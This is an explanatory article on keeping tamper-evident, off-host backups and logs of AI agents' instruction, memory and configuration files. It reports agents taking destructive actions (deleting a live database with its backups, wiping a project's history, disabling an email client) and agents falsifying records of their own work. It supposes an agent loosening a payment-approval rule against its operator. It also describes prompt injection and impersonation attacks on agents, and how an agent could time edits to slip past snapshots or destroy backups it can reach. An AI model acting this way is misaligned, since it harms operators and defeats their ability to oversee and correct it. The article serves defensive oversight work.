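# Tamper-evident off-host backups of AI agent state: how append-only logs help detect unauthorised changes

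## Which files shape an AI agent's behaviour, and what does a backup record about them?

Tamper-evident off-host backup keeps track of the files that steer an AI agent. A program repeatedly copies those files to a system the agent cannot alter, and logs each copy in a record where later edits leave a visible trace. The operator, the person or firm responsible for the agent, can then look up what the files contained on a given day and restore an earlier version. The techniques are old ones from computer security, but they now protect something new, since many agents can rewrite the files they take their instructions from.

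An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and produces text requesting an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Because the model can only produce text, the software around it, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" in much the same sense, for a system that can plan and act towards a goal over many rounds. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened during the run. The usual record of an agent's work therefore comes from the same program that carried out the work.

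Stored files matter because the model retains nothing from one session to the next. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that every session starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and that files carry knowledge across sessions. The harness loads these files into the model's input. According to *Memorix* (2026), rule files at the top of a project are loaded in full before the loop begins, a rule file in a subfolder takes effect only once the agent works there, and ordinary files are loaded only when the agent opens them. An edit to a text file can therefore change what the agent does in later sessions, even if nobody has changed the model or the program.

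### Instructions, memory and configuration

Agent state is the stored material that influences what an agent does later. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) call it "self-state" and define it as the files that, if changed, can influence the agent's future decisions, tool use or retained knowledge. They sort it into three kinds. The example files below come from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and on which Chen and colleagues modelled their test system.

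| Kind of state | What it holds | Example file | Changes in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Persona, assumptions about the user, rules of behaviour, guidance on tools | `AGENTS.md` | Sometimes; it depends on the product |
| Memory | Lasting facts, notes on single sessions, notes on single topics | `MEMORY.md` and one dated notes file per day | Constantly; the agent must write here |
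| Configuration | Settings of the running software, scheduled actions | `openclaw.json` | Rarely, and mostly at the operator's request |

Instructions and configuration both look like lists of rules, but they affect an agent differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces its settings whatever the model decides, whereas instructions only guide the model, which may fail to follow them. Editing an instruction file therefore makes some behaviour more or less likely, while editing the settings can make a previously impossible action possible.

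An agent's memory has to be writable, but agents differ in whether they also write their own instructions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found several that load instructions written by the user and never update them, and two, Cline and Gemini CLI, in which the model writes persistent instructions for itself. Claude Code is between these, because people write its instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, and the agent keeps its own notes separately. OpenClaw goes furthest in having the agent edit its own instructions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default text of the instruction file, directs the agent to update that file when it has learned a lesson. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which sets the persona, invites the agent to revise it and asks it to tell the user when it does, but the agent can edit that request too, and it is no more binding than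 any other instruction. An edit to the instruction file that would look odd in Claude Code may therefore be routine in OpenClaw. Routine edits to agent state in general are common. In 150 of the 236 ordinary sessions that Chen and colleagues ran, the agent changed at least one item of state.

File names are a poor guide to what belongs in a backup. Chen and colleagues list `TOOLS.md` among the instruction files and `HEARTBEAT.md`, a checklist for recurring tasks, under configuration. The file map in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the project's guide to where an agent's files are stored, includes neither file, and notes on tools are now a section of `AGENTS.md`. An operator who backs up a fixed list of names from an older version may miss whatever has replaced them.

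### One agent over one day

In this invented example, an agent handles supplier emails and pays invoices for a small furniture workshop. Its owner, Marta, runs it on an office computer, with files laid out as in OpenClaw. A backup program takes a snapshot (a copy of the agent's state at one moment) at 07:00 and 19:00.

On Tuesday 3 March, at 10:40, Marta mentions that a timber merchant has stopped delivering on Fridays, and the agent adds a line about it to `MEMORY.md`. At 15:12 a line of `AGENTS.md` changes. At 16:05 the agent pays an invoice for £2,300 without asking anyone. A comparison of the two snapshots gives the following, with a minus sign before text that has gone and a plus sign before text that is new:

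```
MEMORY.md
+ Hollis Timber no longer delivers on Fridays.

AGENTS.md
- Ask Marta before paying any invoice over £500.
+ Ask Marta before paying any invoice over £5000.
```

The comparison shows Marta which files and lines changed and what the old wording was, without relying on the agent's account of what it did. It also shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since the harmless change added a whole sentence and the one that matters added a single zero. Chen and colleagues put edits of four bytes or fewer, such as a flipped digit, in a separate class, partly because edits that small can resemble the agent's normal writing in size.

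The two snapshots place the `AGENTS.md` edit within a twelve-hour window but do not record that it happened at 15:12. They also do not identify the program that made the edit or the message that led to it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, lists provenance (the source, the time and the processing that produced an item) as one of six properties of anything an agent stores. The snapshots supply only an approximate time for the edit's provenance.

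### Why the line might have changed

At least three histories would leave exactly the same two lines behind.

The agent may have made a mistake. Perhaps Marta wrote that morning that one order of oak, just under £5,000, could go through without her approval, and the agent turned that exception into a general rule. Real agents make similar mistakes, some of them drastic. Shapira and colleagues ran a trial in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents built on OpenClaw. One agent was under pressure to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client altogether without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

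Planted text may have misled the agent. For example, an invoice might contain a sentence telling the agent about a new approval limit. In this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text into material that the agent will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) documents a run on a working OpenClaw installation with four unread emails, one of which posed as a note from the owner to himself. The agent wrote the attacker's text into its lasting profile of the user, then gave the user a summary that left that email out. Attackers do not need to hide the text. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a stranger took the owner's display name, opened a new private chat, and had the agent delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona.

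Or the agent may have acted against its operator's wishes, with no misunderstanding and no outsider behind the edit. It might have loosened the approval rule because the rule held up payments it was assigned to complete. This is the hardest of the three explanations to establish, because it depends on why the agent made the edit, and a changed file is not evidence of that. Shapira and colleagues use "believed" and "refused" only to describe an agent's observable behaviour and what it reported.

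Chen and colleagues analyse attacks that use planted text. In their threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do and what the defender may rely on, the attacker has no direct access to the machine but can place content in documents, web pages, messages or tool results that the agent reads. They assume this works and that the agent then carries out the attacker's aims under its own user account and with its own permissions. A malicious edit to `AGENTS.md` can therefore come from the same account, and use the same operation, as a legitimate one. An agent that turned against its operator unprompted would have those same permissions, which suggests that much of the analysis also applies to that case, although Chen and colleagues discuss only an outside attacker.

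The threat model treats the core of the operating system as trusted, along with the programs that monitor the agent, enforce policy and make backups, and the storage those programs use. All of these run under a different account from the agent's, and the agent has no legitimate way to write to them. The model excludes attackers with direct access to the machine, attacks on the language model's weights or training, and anyone who controls the agent and its defences at once. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point, but real installations do not always meet them. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and there is little reason to trust a backup program on the same machine as such an agent.

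### Preventing, detecting and undoing a change

A defence could do three things for Marta, and Chen and colleagues attach a separate decision to each. Prevention means stopping the edit before it reaches the disk, which requires deciding which updates may proceed. Making `AGENTS.md` unchangeable would block the 15:12 edit, but also every lesson the agent is supposed to write there under the OpenClaw template. Detection means noticing the edit afterwards and deciding whether it was an attack or ordinary upkeep. Recovery, their term for undoing the edit, means choosing an earlier version to restore. Restoring the whole 07:00 snapshot would bring back the £500 limit but lose the note about Friday deliveries.

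Prevention, detection and recovery do not have to happen in sequence. Marta may spot the £2,300 payment on a bank statement and restore the old file even if no detector raised an alarm. Snapshots and logs help with detection and recovery, but they do not prevent the edit.

### Hashes, logs and the limits of an intact record

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data. It lets a program detect that a file has changed without comparing the two versions line by line. SHA-256, the procedure that Chen and colleagues used for their file lists, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, while one extra zero in `AGENTS.md` gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Two different files could in principle share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256. The hash contains none of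 the file's text, so Marta still needs the snapshots to see which line changed. The procedure isn't secret, so an agent that edits a file can compute the new hash as easily as the backup program can. The old hash is therefore useful only where the agent cannot replace it.

A backup snapshot holds the contents of an agent's files at one moment, while a log records each tool call, message or payment, usually with its time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. Marta's evening snapshot contains a rule under which a payment of £2,300 needs no approval, but not the payment itself. The log should contain the payment, but its entry for 15:12 may record only "ran a command", in which case the wording of the new rule survives only in the snapshot. OpenClaw calls its dated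 notes a "daily memory log", but they count as memory because the agent writes them and can rewrite them. The private repository that OpenClaw recommends as a backup covers the instruction and memory files. The configuration file and session transcripts are in a separate folder, which the project's guide tells users to keep out of the repository. An operator who made only that backup would have no log of actions and no way to see whether a setting had changed. OpenClaw documents separate archives and offsite copies for those files.

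Integrity and completeness are also separate properties, and hashes mainly help to check integrity. A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were added, and it is complete if everything that belonged in it was added. Zhao and colleagues borrow the idea of completeness from financial auditing, where an auditor checks that the recorded transactions took place and, separately, that none are missing. Dai and colleagues show that when a harness computes hashes over its own record, they establish that the record has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not whether what it wrote was true. If the workshop agent's harness never made an entry for the edit at 15:12, the hashes of all the remaining entries would still match. Snapshots can also be intact but incomplete. If the line in `AGENTS.md` had gone back to £500 at 18:30, both of Tuesday's copies would be intact,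 and identical in that file, but the agent would have paid £2,300 under a rule that appears in neither.

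## Why must the copy be kept where the agent cannot write?

Marta can restore Tuesday's £500 limit only if the 07:00 snapshot still exists and is unaltered. If the agent's user account can write to the snapshot folder, whatever changed `AGENTS.md` could also change or delete the copies. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by storing backups under two different accounts.

### The same backup under two accounts

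Each case began with the files an agent had left after a session. The researchers took a snapshot, made one legitimate update, corrupted the state and ran a restore. The backups belonged either to the agent's own user account or to a protected account whose files the agent could not alter. The attack either corrupted only the live files or also destroyed every backup the agent could reach.

| Backups held under | Attack on the live files only | Attack on the live files and reachable backups |
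|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Restore succeeded | Restore failed; no backup was left |
| A protected account | Restore succeeded | Restore succeeded |

Chen and colleagues counted a restore as a success if the files matched the snapshot byte for byte and the system then passed a separate health check. They then tried eight more attacks against state with protected backups, covering the different kinds of state and file operation. All eight restores met both conditions.

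An account can, unsurprisingly, delete files it owns. The more useful result is that the unprotected backup did as well as the protected one when the attack left backups alone, so an operator who tests a backup by damaging a file and restoring it would see both arrangements pass. The experiment is small, with four main cases on one Linux test system, and the researchers knew in advance which snapshot was good. By design, each successful restore also discarded the legitimate update made after the snapshot.

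Marking the backups read-only does not fully protect them. In a separate test on `MEMORY.md`, Chen and colleagues tried six ways of changing or removing a file under five kinds of protection. When the agent's account owned the read-only file, the agent could not overwrite, add to or shorten it. It could still delete the file, replace it with another, or clear the read-only flag and then write. Transferring ownership to the administrator account stopped the agent from clearing the flag, but the agent could still delete or replace the file, because on Linux those actions depend on the folder's permissions.

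Three stronger controls blocked all six operations. One was the immutable attribute, a file-system flag that normally only an administrator can set or clear, and the others were AppArmor and Landlock, two Linux mechanisms that limit what a program may do. They also blocked an edit that the operator had approved, which makes them awkward for a live memory file but hardly matters for a finished snapshot that nobody needs to edit. However, an agent with administrator access can normally clear the immutable attribute, and Shapira and colleagues gave some of their agents that access. Moving the copies to another machine helps only if the agent's machine holds no credential that can alter them there.

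### A database deleted along with its backups

An agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, even though the data was stored on another company's machines. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X in April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway and that held the live database. Crane said that a single call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, deleted the database and the volume's backups in nine seconds.

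Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, but this token covered the whole account. Railway's API handled the request like any other authenticated command and deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion made through Railway's web dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours.

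The backups were no help because they depended on the volume they were meant to protect. According to Railway's *Backups* documentation, each backup stores only the data it does not share with the volume or other backups. The documentation still lists a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups are useful after a bad edit or a failed upgrade, when the volume still exists.

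Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not specify which copies Railway used. If it used the disaster backups, the data came from copies that the agent could not reach with the token it had found. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

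Other customers had less reason to expect their data back. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), someone asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a running database cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment, but was told that the two cases were very different. A grace period for deleted volumes does not cover a command that leaves the volume in place and changes its contents. Marta would have the same difficulty, because changing £500 to £5000 deletes no file that could be restored.

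### A project deleted along with its history

In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted a project together with its local version history. The post has since disappeared, and the details rest on the developer's account alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked the agent to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old test copy contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that point to another location), which led to the live files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* adds that the agent wrote its own clean-up script, which protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them. The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds.

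The project used Git, which records successive versions of files. Git keeps that record in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of the record too. An index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the contents or history needed to rebuild the files. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, which stores copies of Git projects online.

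A Git history that never leaves the agent's workspace is much like the same-account backup in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. It can undo ordinary mistakes until one of them reaches the hidden folder where Git stores the history. Sending the history to a remote server is a large improvement, but many servers let anyone who can upload new versions also replace the old ones, unless the owner has turned that off.

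Neither account describes an attacker or an agent that set out to destroy backups, so the case for separate storage doesn't depend on expecting malice from agents. Logs need the same separation, also because agents have falsified records of their own actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts examined.

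### Five permissions

PocketOS's data was on a different machine from the agent, but the agent's token could still delete it. Whether a copy is out of the agent's reach therefore depends on what each credential permits. Five permissions matter for a backup.

Read permission lets someone list and fetch the copies, and restoring a backup requires it. Reading cannot damage a backup, but it exposes whatever the agent's files used to contain, which may include passwords that have since been deleted.

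Permission to add lets a program store new data without changing what is already there. A program that uploads snapshots needs little more than this. If a separate machine collects the snapshots, the agent's machine needs no permission on the storage.

A program with permission to overwrite can replace the contents of an existing copy while keeping its name. This can be worse than deletion for anyone trying to establish what happened. Marta would notice if Tuesday's 07:00 snapshot were missing, but a rewritten snapshot with £5000 in it would look like all the others and make it seem that the limit had never changed.

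Anyone with permission to delete the copy can remove it. Somebody will eventually need that permission, because old snapshots accumulate and storage costs money, but the agent's machine does not need it.

A retention period is the time during which the storage system blocks deletion of a copy. Permission to shorten that period is a less obvious form of permission to delete, because someone who can move its end from next year to today can delete the copy today. Permission to lengthen the period doesn't create this risk, though it can increase storage costs.

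The table shows what an ordinary client, such as a backup program, can do with a stored copy under several arrangements. "Add" means adding new material beside the copy.

| Where the copy is | Read | Add | Overwrite | Delete | Shorten retention | Who can override the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder owned by the agent's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No period to shorten | The agent already has full control |
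| Append-only repository | Yes | Yes | No | No | No period to shorten | Anyone with direct access to the storage behind it |
| Write-once disc | Yes | Until it is full | No | No | No period to shorten | Anyone who can destroy the disc |
| Cloud object locked in governance mode | If allowed | If allowed | No | No | No | Users with a special bypass permission |
| Cloud object locked in compliance mode | If allowed | If allowed | No | No | No | Nobody, except by deleting the whole cloud account |
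| Cloud object under a legal hold | If allowed | If allowed | No | No | No end date to shorten | Users with permission to remove the hold |

### Append-only repositories

An append-only repository is a backup store that accepts new data but refuses requests to change or remove what it already holds. *Security considerations in append-only mode*, part of the documentation for the backup program rustic, describes this arrangement. It is meant to stop a compromised machine from deleting its own backups, for example after an infection with ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays. The server in front of the storage enforces the rule, so the client cannot switch it off. Few standard storage services have such a mode, according to the same document, so an operator cannot assume that rented storage will provide it.

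PyRestServer, a server for backups made with the program restic, lets a client in append-only mode create a backup, list the snapshots and restore one. The commands that drop a snapshot from the list (`forget`) and free the space it used (`prune`) fail. According to the documentation, administrators can still delete backups by going to the storage directly. If the workshop's server ran on the same office computer as the agent, and the agent had administrator rights, the agent could delete the backups that way too.

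An attacker who can only add snapshots may still be able to get existing ones deleted. Disk space is limited, so operators usually have a clean-up job that removes old snapshots. With restic they can set a policy, such as a number of daily, weekly and monthly snapshots to keep, and the program removes the rest. restic's *Removing backup snapshots* warns that combining such a policy with an append-only repository raises security problems. The forum thread *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?* quotes advice from restic's documentation not to run that clean-up automatically if a possibly compromised machine can write to the repository. An attacker could add fake snapshots, and the policy might then treat the genuine ones as surplus. The clean-up job, which is allowed to delete snapshots, would then remove them.

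The remedy in rustic's documentation is a time-based rule that keeps every snapshot made within a set period, however many there are. The person who started the forum thread considered fourteen days, reasoning that an attacker would have to wait that long after breaking in to delete the backups, and that the owner would probably use the computer in the meantime. The owner of an unattended agent may not check it that often, so the period may need to be longer.

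### Write-once storage and locked cloud objects

Write-once storage lets a client record data once and read it many times. A recordable disc enforces this physically, because the laser makes a permanent mark. Cloud providers enforce it in software, so the strength of the protection depends on who may change the settings.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a feature called Object Lock in its S3 storage service, which stores files as objects in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the feature works only in buckets that keep multiple versions of an object, and each lock applies to a single version. Suppose that Marta's backup program uploads `AGENTS.md` to a locked bucket, and that the agent obtains the program's credential and uploads its own text under the same name. S3 accepts the upload and makes it the current version, but the earlier version stays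 locked.

Deleting an object can also hide a locked version without removing it. A request to delete that specific version fails, but a request that gives only the object's name succeeds and places a delete marker on top. A restore program that fetches only the current version could therefore return the agent's text or nothing, even though the good copy is intact. Marta would need to request that copy by its version identifier.

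AWS offers two strengths of timed lock. In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked version or alter its lock, but an operator can permit chosen users to bypass the protection. A program must request the bypass explicitly each time, whereas the AWS web console includes the request by default. A person with this permission who clicks delete in the console may therefore remove a locked snapshot without deciding to override the lock, and so might an agent that controls that person's browser.

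In compliance mode, not even the root user, who otherwise has complete control of the account, can delete the locked version or shorten its retention period. Users with the right permission can still extend the period. According to AWS, the only way to remove the version early is to delete the account. This makes the account the weak point, and the PocketOS case shows how a credential for an entire account can end up in a file on an agent's machine. Keeping the backups in a separate account, with none of its administrative credentials on that machine, avoids this problem.

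A legal hold instead lasts until someone removes it, which suits a snapshot that has become evidence in a dispute. But any user with the relevant permission can place or lift a hold, so it gives little protection against a person or program with that permission.

A backup program can also weaken a lock without shortening an existing retention period. An operator can set a default period for a whole bucket, but an upload that specifies its own period overrides the default. A program with permission to set retention could therefore store a snapshot that becomes deletable almost at once. AWS lets the bucket's owner set a minimum period to prevent this. A simpler precaution is to withhold that permission from the backup program so that the default applies.

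AWS also has a variant for when the right end date isn't known in advance. The operator places an "event hold" on a version and chooses a duration, and the countdown starts only when someone releases the hold. With a duration of one year, a hold released on 1 January 2027 keeps the version locked until 1 January 2028. Once S3 has calculated that end date, reducing the duration does not bring it forward. AWS suggests the variant for keeping a recovery window against ransomware or accidental deletion. It would also suit an agent's snapshots, because the operator may not know that an edit matters until months later.

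### Storage that keeps every version

The idea behind these products predates AI agents. In 2000, Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed in *Self-Securing Storage* that a storage device should protect its contents even from the computer it serves. The device records every request and keeps old versions of the data for a fixed period, whatever commands the computer's operating system sends. An intruder who controls the computer can still send a command to overwrite a file, and later reads will return the new contents. But the old contents stay on the device until the period ends, and an administrator can use them to work out what the intruder did and repair the damage.

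This works because the device is a separate system with a narrow connection to its client, so controlling the client does not give control of the software inside the device. *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of SCSI, a standard set of commands for disks, and CIFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. It also points out that the device can watch for suspicious requests as they arrive, in addition to keeping the evidence.

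Keeping every version of the data looked practical even on the disks of 2000. *Design and Implementation of a Self-Securing Storage Device* (Strunk et al., 2000) reported performance comparable to that of conventional storage and estimated that a disk could reasonably hold several weeks of all versions, especially if it stored only the differences between them and compressed the data. An agent's instructions and memory are mostly short text files, so they should need little space by comparison.

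The twice-daily backup in Marta's workshop does not fully meet this principle. Even if her snapshots are locked, they miss any edit made and reversed between two of them. A device that kept every version would still have that edit, as long as someone looked before the retention window ended.

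## How are an agent's files copied continuously?

Every twelve hours, the backup program in Marta's workshop lists the files that count as agent state, reads them, computes a hash of each and sends the receiving system whatever has changed since the last run. The receiver records when the data arrived and confirms that it has stored everything. Copying becomes continuous when the program repeats these steps every few minutes, or after every change to a file.

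### From the file list to the receipt

Listing the files to back up by pattern works better than listing them by name, because a pattern also covers files created later. Chen and colleagues list an agent's dated notes as `memory/*.md`, which matches every `.md` file in the `memory` folder. They also include `credentials/.env`, because it determines which services the agent can use. An operator who doesn't want passwords in the backup could store only that file's hash, which would reveal a change but could not restore the old contents.

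Some of an agent's state is easy to overlook when copying its files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes Enoch, an open-source agent framework that separates its program from each agent's private state. Copying only the program would miss the agent's memory and configuration, as well as its task queues, schedules and cursors (markers of how far the agent has got in an outside service).

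A framework's built-in way of saving an agent may also miss some of its files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined twelve systems that save and restore agents. One group saves what the framework manages, such as the conversation, pending steps and memory, but not the files in the agent's workspace, so `AGENTS.md` could be missing. OpenClaw's backup command, `openclaw backup create`, has a dry-run option that lists what it would archive, so an operator can check for missing files before making the backup.

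Once the program has read the files, it compares their hashes with those from the previous run. At 19:00 on Tuesday the result might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
AGENTS.md        7c1e   changed     send
MEMORY.md        b05a   changed     send
SOUL.md          2f94   unchanged   skip
openclaw.json    e83d   unchanged   skip
```

To save time, many backup programs read only the files whose size or timestamps have changed. This is risky for agent state, because changing £500 to £900 leaves the size the same, and the account that owns a file can set its modification time back. An agent's text files are usually small enough to read and hash in full on every backup run.

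Frequent copies add little data if the program sends only what is new. In an example from restic's *Backing up*, a snapshot taken after a change to a 22-byte file added 1.116 KiB to the repository, nearly all of it data about folders. Larger files can be sent in parts. Borg, another backup program, cuts a file into pieces and stores only those it does not already have, as its *Additional Notes* explains.

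The receiver should record the arrival time itself, because the time written on a snapshot comes from the agent's machine, and restic has an option to set it by hand. In *Security suggestion for append-only servers*, a thread on restic's forum, one user proposed that the server accept only snapshots dated within an hour of the current time. Someone replied that the server cannot decrypt a snapshot and so cannot verify the time inside it, although the storage system's timestamp for the uploaded file might work instead.

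Borg's append-only mode lists every transaction with its time, which an administrator could use to recover from a break-in. In the documentation's example, the attacker got in at 15:54:00, so the administrator discards every transaction from 15:54:23 onwards and returns to the one at 15:53:52.

A receipt has to show whether a copy is full or partial. restic used to report success whenever it created a snapshot, even if it had failed to read some files. It now returns exit code 0 for a complete backup, 3 for an incomplete snapshot and 1 if it created none. The difference matters for agents because one type of attack that Chen and colleagues catalogue changes a file's permissions so that later reads fail. A backup program running under another account might then store everything except that file.

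### Files that change during the copy

Copying a file takes time, and another program may write to the file before the copy is finished. The risk is small for a short text file but larger for a database, where one update may change several parts of the file that have to agree with each other. Suppose the workshop agent kept its supplier records in SQLite, a widely used database that stores its contents in an ordinary file, and updated them during a backup. The copy could then contain the start of the file from before the update and the end from after it. According to SQLite's documentation, such a mixture can be corrupt.

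In one common mode, SQLite first writes changes to a second file, the write-ahead log, and moves them into the main file later. A copy of the main file alone can therefore miss updates completed minutes earlier, according to the tutorial *Back up SQLite safely*.

In the forum thread *Time Machine created corrupted backups of SQLite databases*, a developer described what this kind of failure can look like. A customer could not open databases restored from Time Machine, Apple's backup program. In the developer's own backup, the file was the right size but thousands of records were missing. Another participant suggested that the backup might have run while the database was open.

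The usual solution is to have the database software make the copy. SQLite's online backup interface copies a few pages at a time and locks the database only while reading, so the agent can keep working. The finished copy is a snapshot of a single moment. Write-ahead mode helps because SQLite gives each reader only the updates that were complete when that reader started.

A backup built into the harness can also damage the database it copies. On Unix-like systems, if one part of a program has an SQLite database open while another part reads the file directly and closes it, the operating system may drop the locks that stop two programs from writing at once. SQLite 3.51.0, released in November 2025, added defences against this, but SQLite's developers do not consider them a complete fix.

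Litestream instead copies the changes as a stream. Its *How it works* describes a background program that continuously reads new entries in SQLite's write-ahead log and sends them elsewhere in numbered batches, each with checksums. A batch never ends in the middle of an update. Litestream also makes a full snapshot every 24 hours by default. To restore the database, it fetches a snapshot and applies the later batches in order. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing batch before the restore begins.

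Separate files can also be inconsistent with each other. If an agent moves a rule from `MEMORY.md` to `AGENTS.md`, a copy made between the two edits could contain the rule twice or not at all. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, avoids this by saving the file system only between the agent's turns. Its harness waits for each command to finish and forbids background processes, so nothing is writing to the files at that point. Most working agents have no such restrictions. When Enoch converts stored state to a new format, it replaces each file in a single step and writes the manifest, the list of what belongs together, last. A backup program can also write its manifest last, so that a snapshot without one is recognisably unfinished.

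Even a perfect copy of the disk leaves out the outside services the agent uses. *Planarian* (2026), which describes software for saving and restoring agent state, requires a restore to keep local and remote state consistent. In Marta's case, restoring the 07:00 files would not return the £2,300, and it would erase any note the agent had made of the payment, so the agent might pay the same invoice again.

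### Push and pull

In a push backup, the agent's machine connects to the backup system and sends the copies. In a pull backup, the backup system connects to the agent's machine and fetches them.

Push requires a credential on the agent's machine. Even if the credential is append-only, an agent that finds it can upload misleading snapshots or fill the storage, and with restic it can also read old snapshots. The advantage of push is privacy, because the agent's machine can encrypt the data before sending it. Borg's *Backing up in pull mode* describes this as the program's usual design, in which clients do not need to trust the server. Comparing two versions of `AGENTS.md` without relying on the agent's machine still requires having the decryption key on another machine.

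Pull backups leave no backup credential for the agent to find, and the agent does not control the schedule. But the backup system holds a credential for the agent's machine. One of Borg's methods gives the server administrator access to the machine's entire file system, and the documentation warns that the server could then do "unlimited damage". To match user names correctly, the same method also runs code from the client's file system on the backup server, which Borg advises only for a client that the operator fully trusts. An operator who is making backups in case the agent misbehaves should not trust the agent's machine that far. Storing numeric user IDs instead of names avoids the need to run the client's code.

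Marta's backup system needs only an account with read-only access to the state files, not administrator access. Someone who broke into the backup system could then use that account to read the agent's instructions and memory, but not to change them.

Borg's documentation also describes a mixed arrangement for a client the operator doesn't trust. The backup server connects to the client and lends it a key for the session, and the client uses the key to connect back and upload its files. Any program on the client that can reach the forwarded connection can also use the key, so the server restricts the key to adding data to one repository. The example commands also pass the encryption passphrase to the client, where an agent with administrator rights could probably capture it.

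### Where the backup program reads the files

Off-host storage protects a copy only after it has arrived. Before that, whoever controls the program that reads the files decides what the copy contains.

| Where the program runs | What the agent could do | Condition of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Stop the program, alter its file list or replace it | Consistent, if the program uses the database's backup interface |
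| Another account on the same machine | Make files unreadable; with administrator rights, anything in the row above | The same, if the account has the access it needs |
| The storage layer beneath the machine | Change the files, but not the program that copies them | Every file at the same instant, as after a power cut |

When an agent framework schedules its own backup command, that command usually runs under the agent's account. Locked storage would then preserve whatever the command sent, including a doctored `AGENTS.md`.

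Many agents run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk the host machine controls. The host can copy that disk without running anything inside the virtual machine, so the agent cannot interfere even if it has administrator rights there. *SPROUT* saves the file system this way after every turn. Successive copies share unchanged content, so each one takes up only as much space as the agent wrote during that turn. The copies also include files that nobody thought to list.

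A frozen disk volume can contain half-finished updates, because the storage layer has no information about which updates are complete. Borg's documentation describes backups made from such volumes as having "crash-like" consistency, because the files look as they would if the machine had suddenly stopped. It describes this as better than nothing but probably not good enough for running databases. That may be too pessimistic for SQLite, which undoes a half-finished update when it next opens a database after a power failure. If the frozen volume contains both the database and its log, the copy should normally open. Other databases may behave differently, which the operator can check by restoring a copy.

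### Snapshots at intervals or a stream of events

Suppose something raises the approval limit and lowers it again five minutes later. If the backup runs once an hour and the change is timed independently of the schedule, the chance that a snapshot falls within those five minutes is 5 in 60, or about 8%. In general, the chance is the time the change lasts divided by the interval between snapshots, up to 100%. On Marta's twelve-hour schedule, it is 5 in 720, or about 0.7%.

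If eight such changes happened at unrelated times, the hourly backup would have about a 50% chance of capturing at least one, because it has an 11 in 12 chance of missing each change and (11/12)⁸ is roughly 0.5.

An agent that can see the snapshot schedule can avoid capture much more often than these figures suggest. Backup jobs often leave their schedule in a file on the machine. The agent could make an edit just after one snapshot and reverse it before the next, so any change shorter than an hour would escape capture. If the backup system instead copies the files at a random moment within each hour, the chance of capture goes back to about 8%. Raising it further requires more frequent snapshots or a record of every change.

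The operating system can supply such a record because it handles every write to a file. Chen and colleagues combined events from five Linux sources, since no single source identified everything they needed, including the program, the file and the result of the operation. They then wrote to, renamed, deleted and changed the permissions of four types of state file, and all sixteen combinations appeared in the merged record. An event stream like this should record a change that lasts five minutes, whenever it happens.

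Event streams can lose events when a computer is busy. The researchers accepted a session only if the sources reported no losses, and all 236 ordinary sessions met that condition. An operator cannot exclude sessions with losses from a working installation, so has to treat lost events as a gap in the record.

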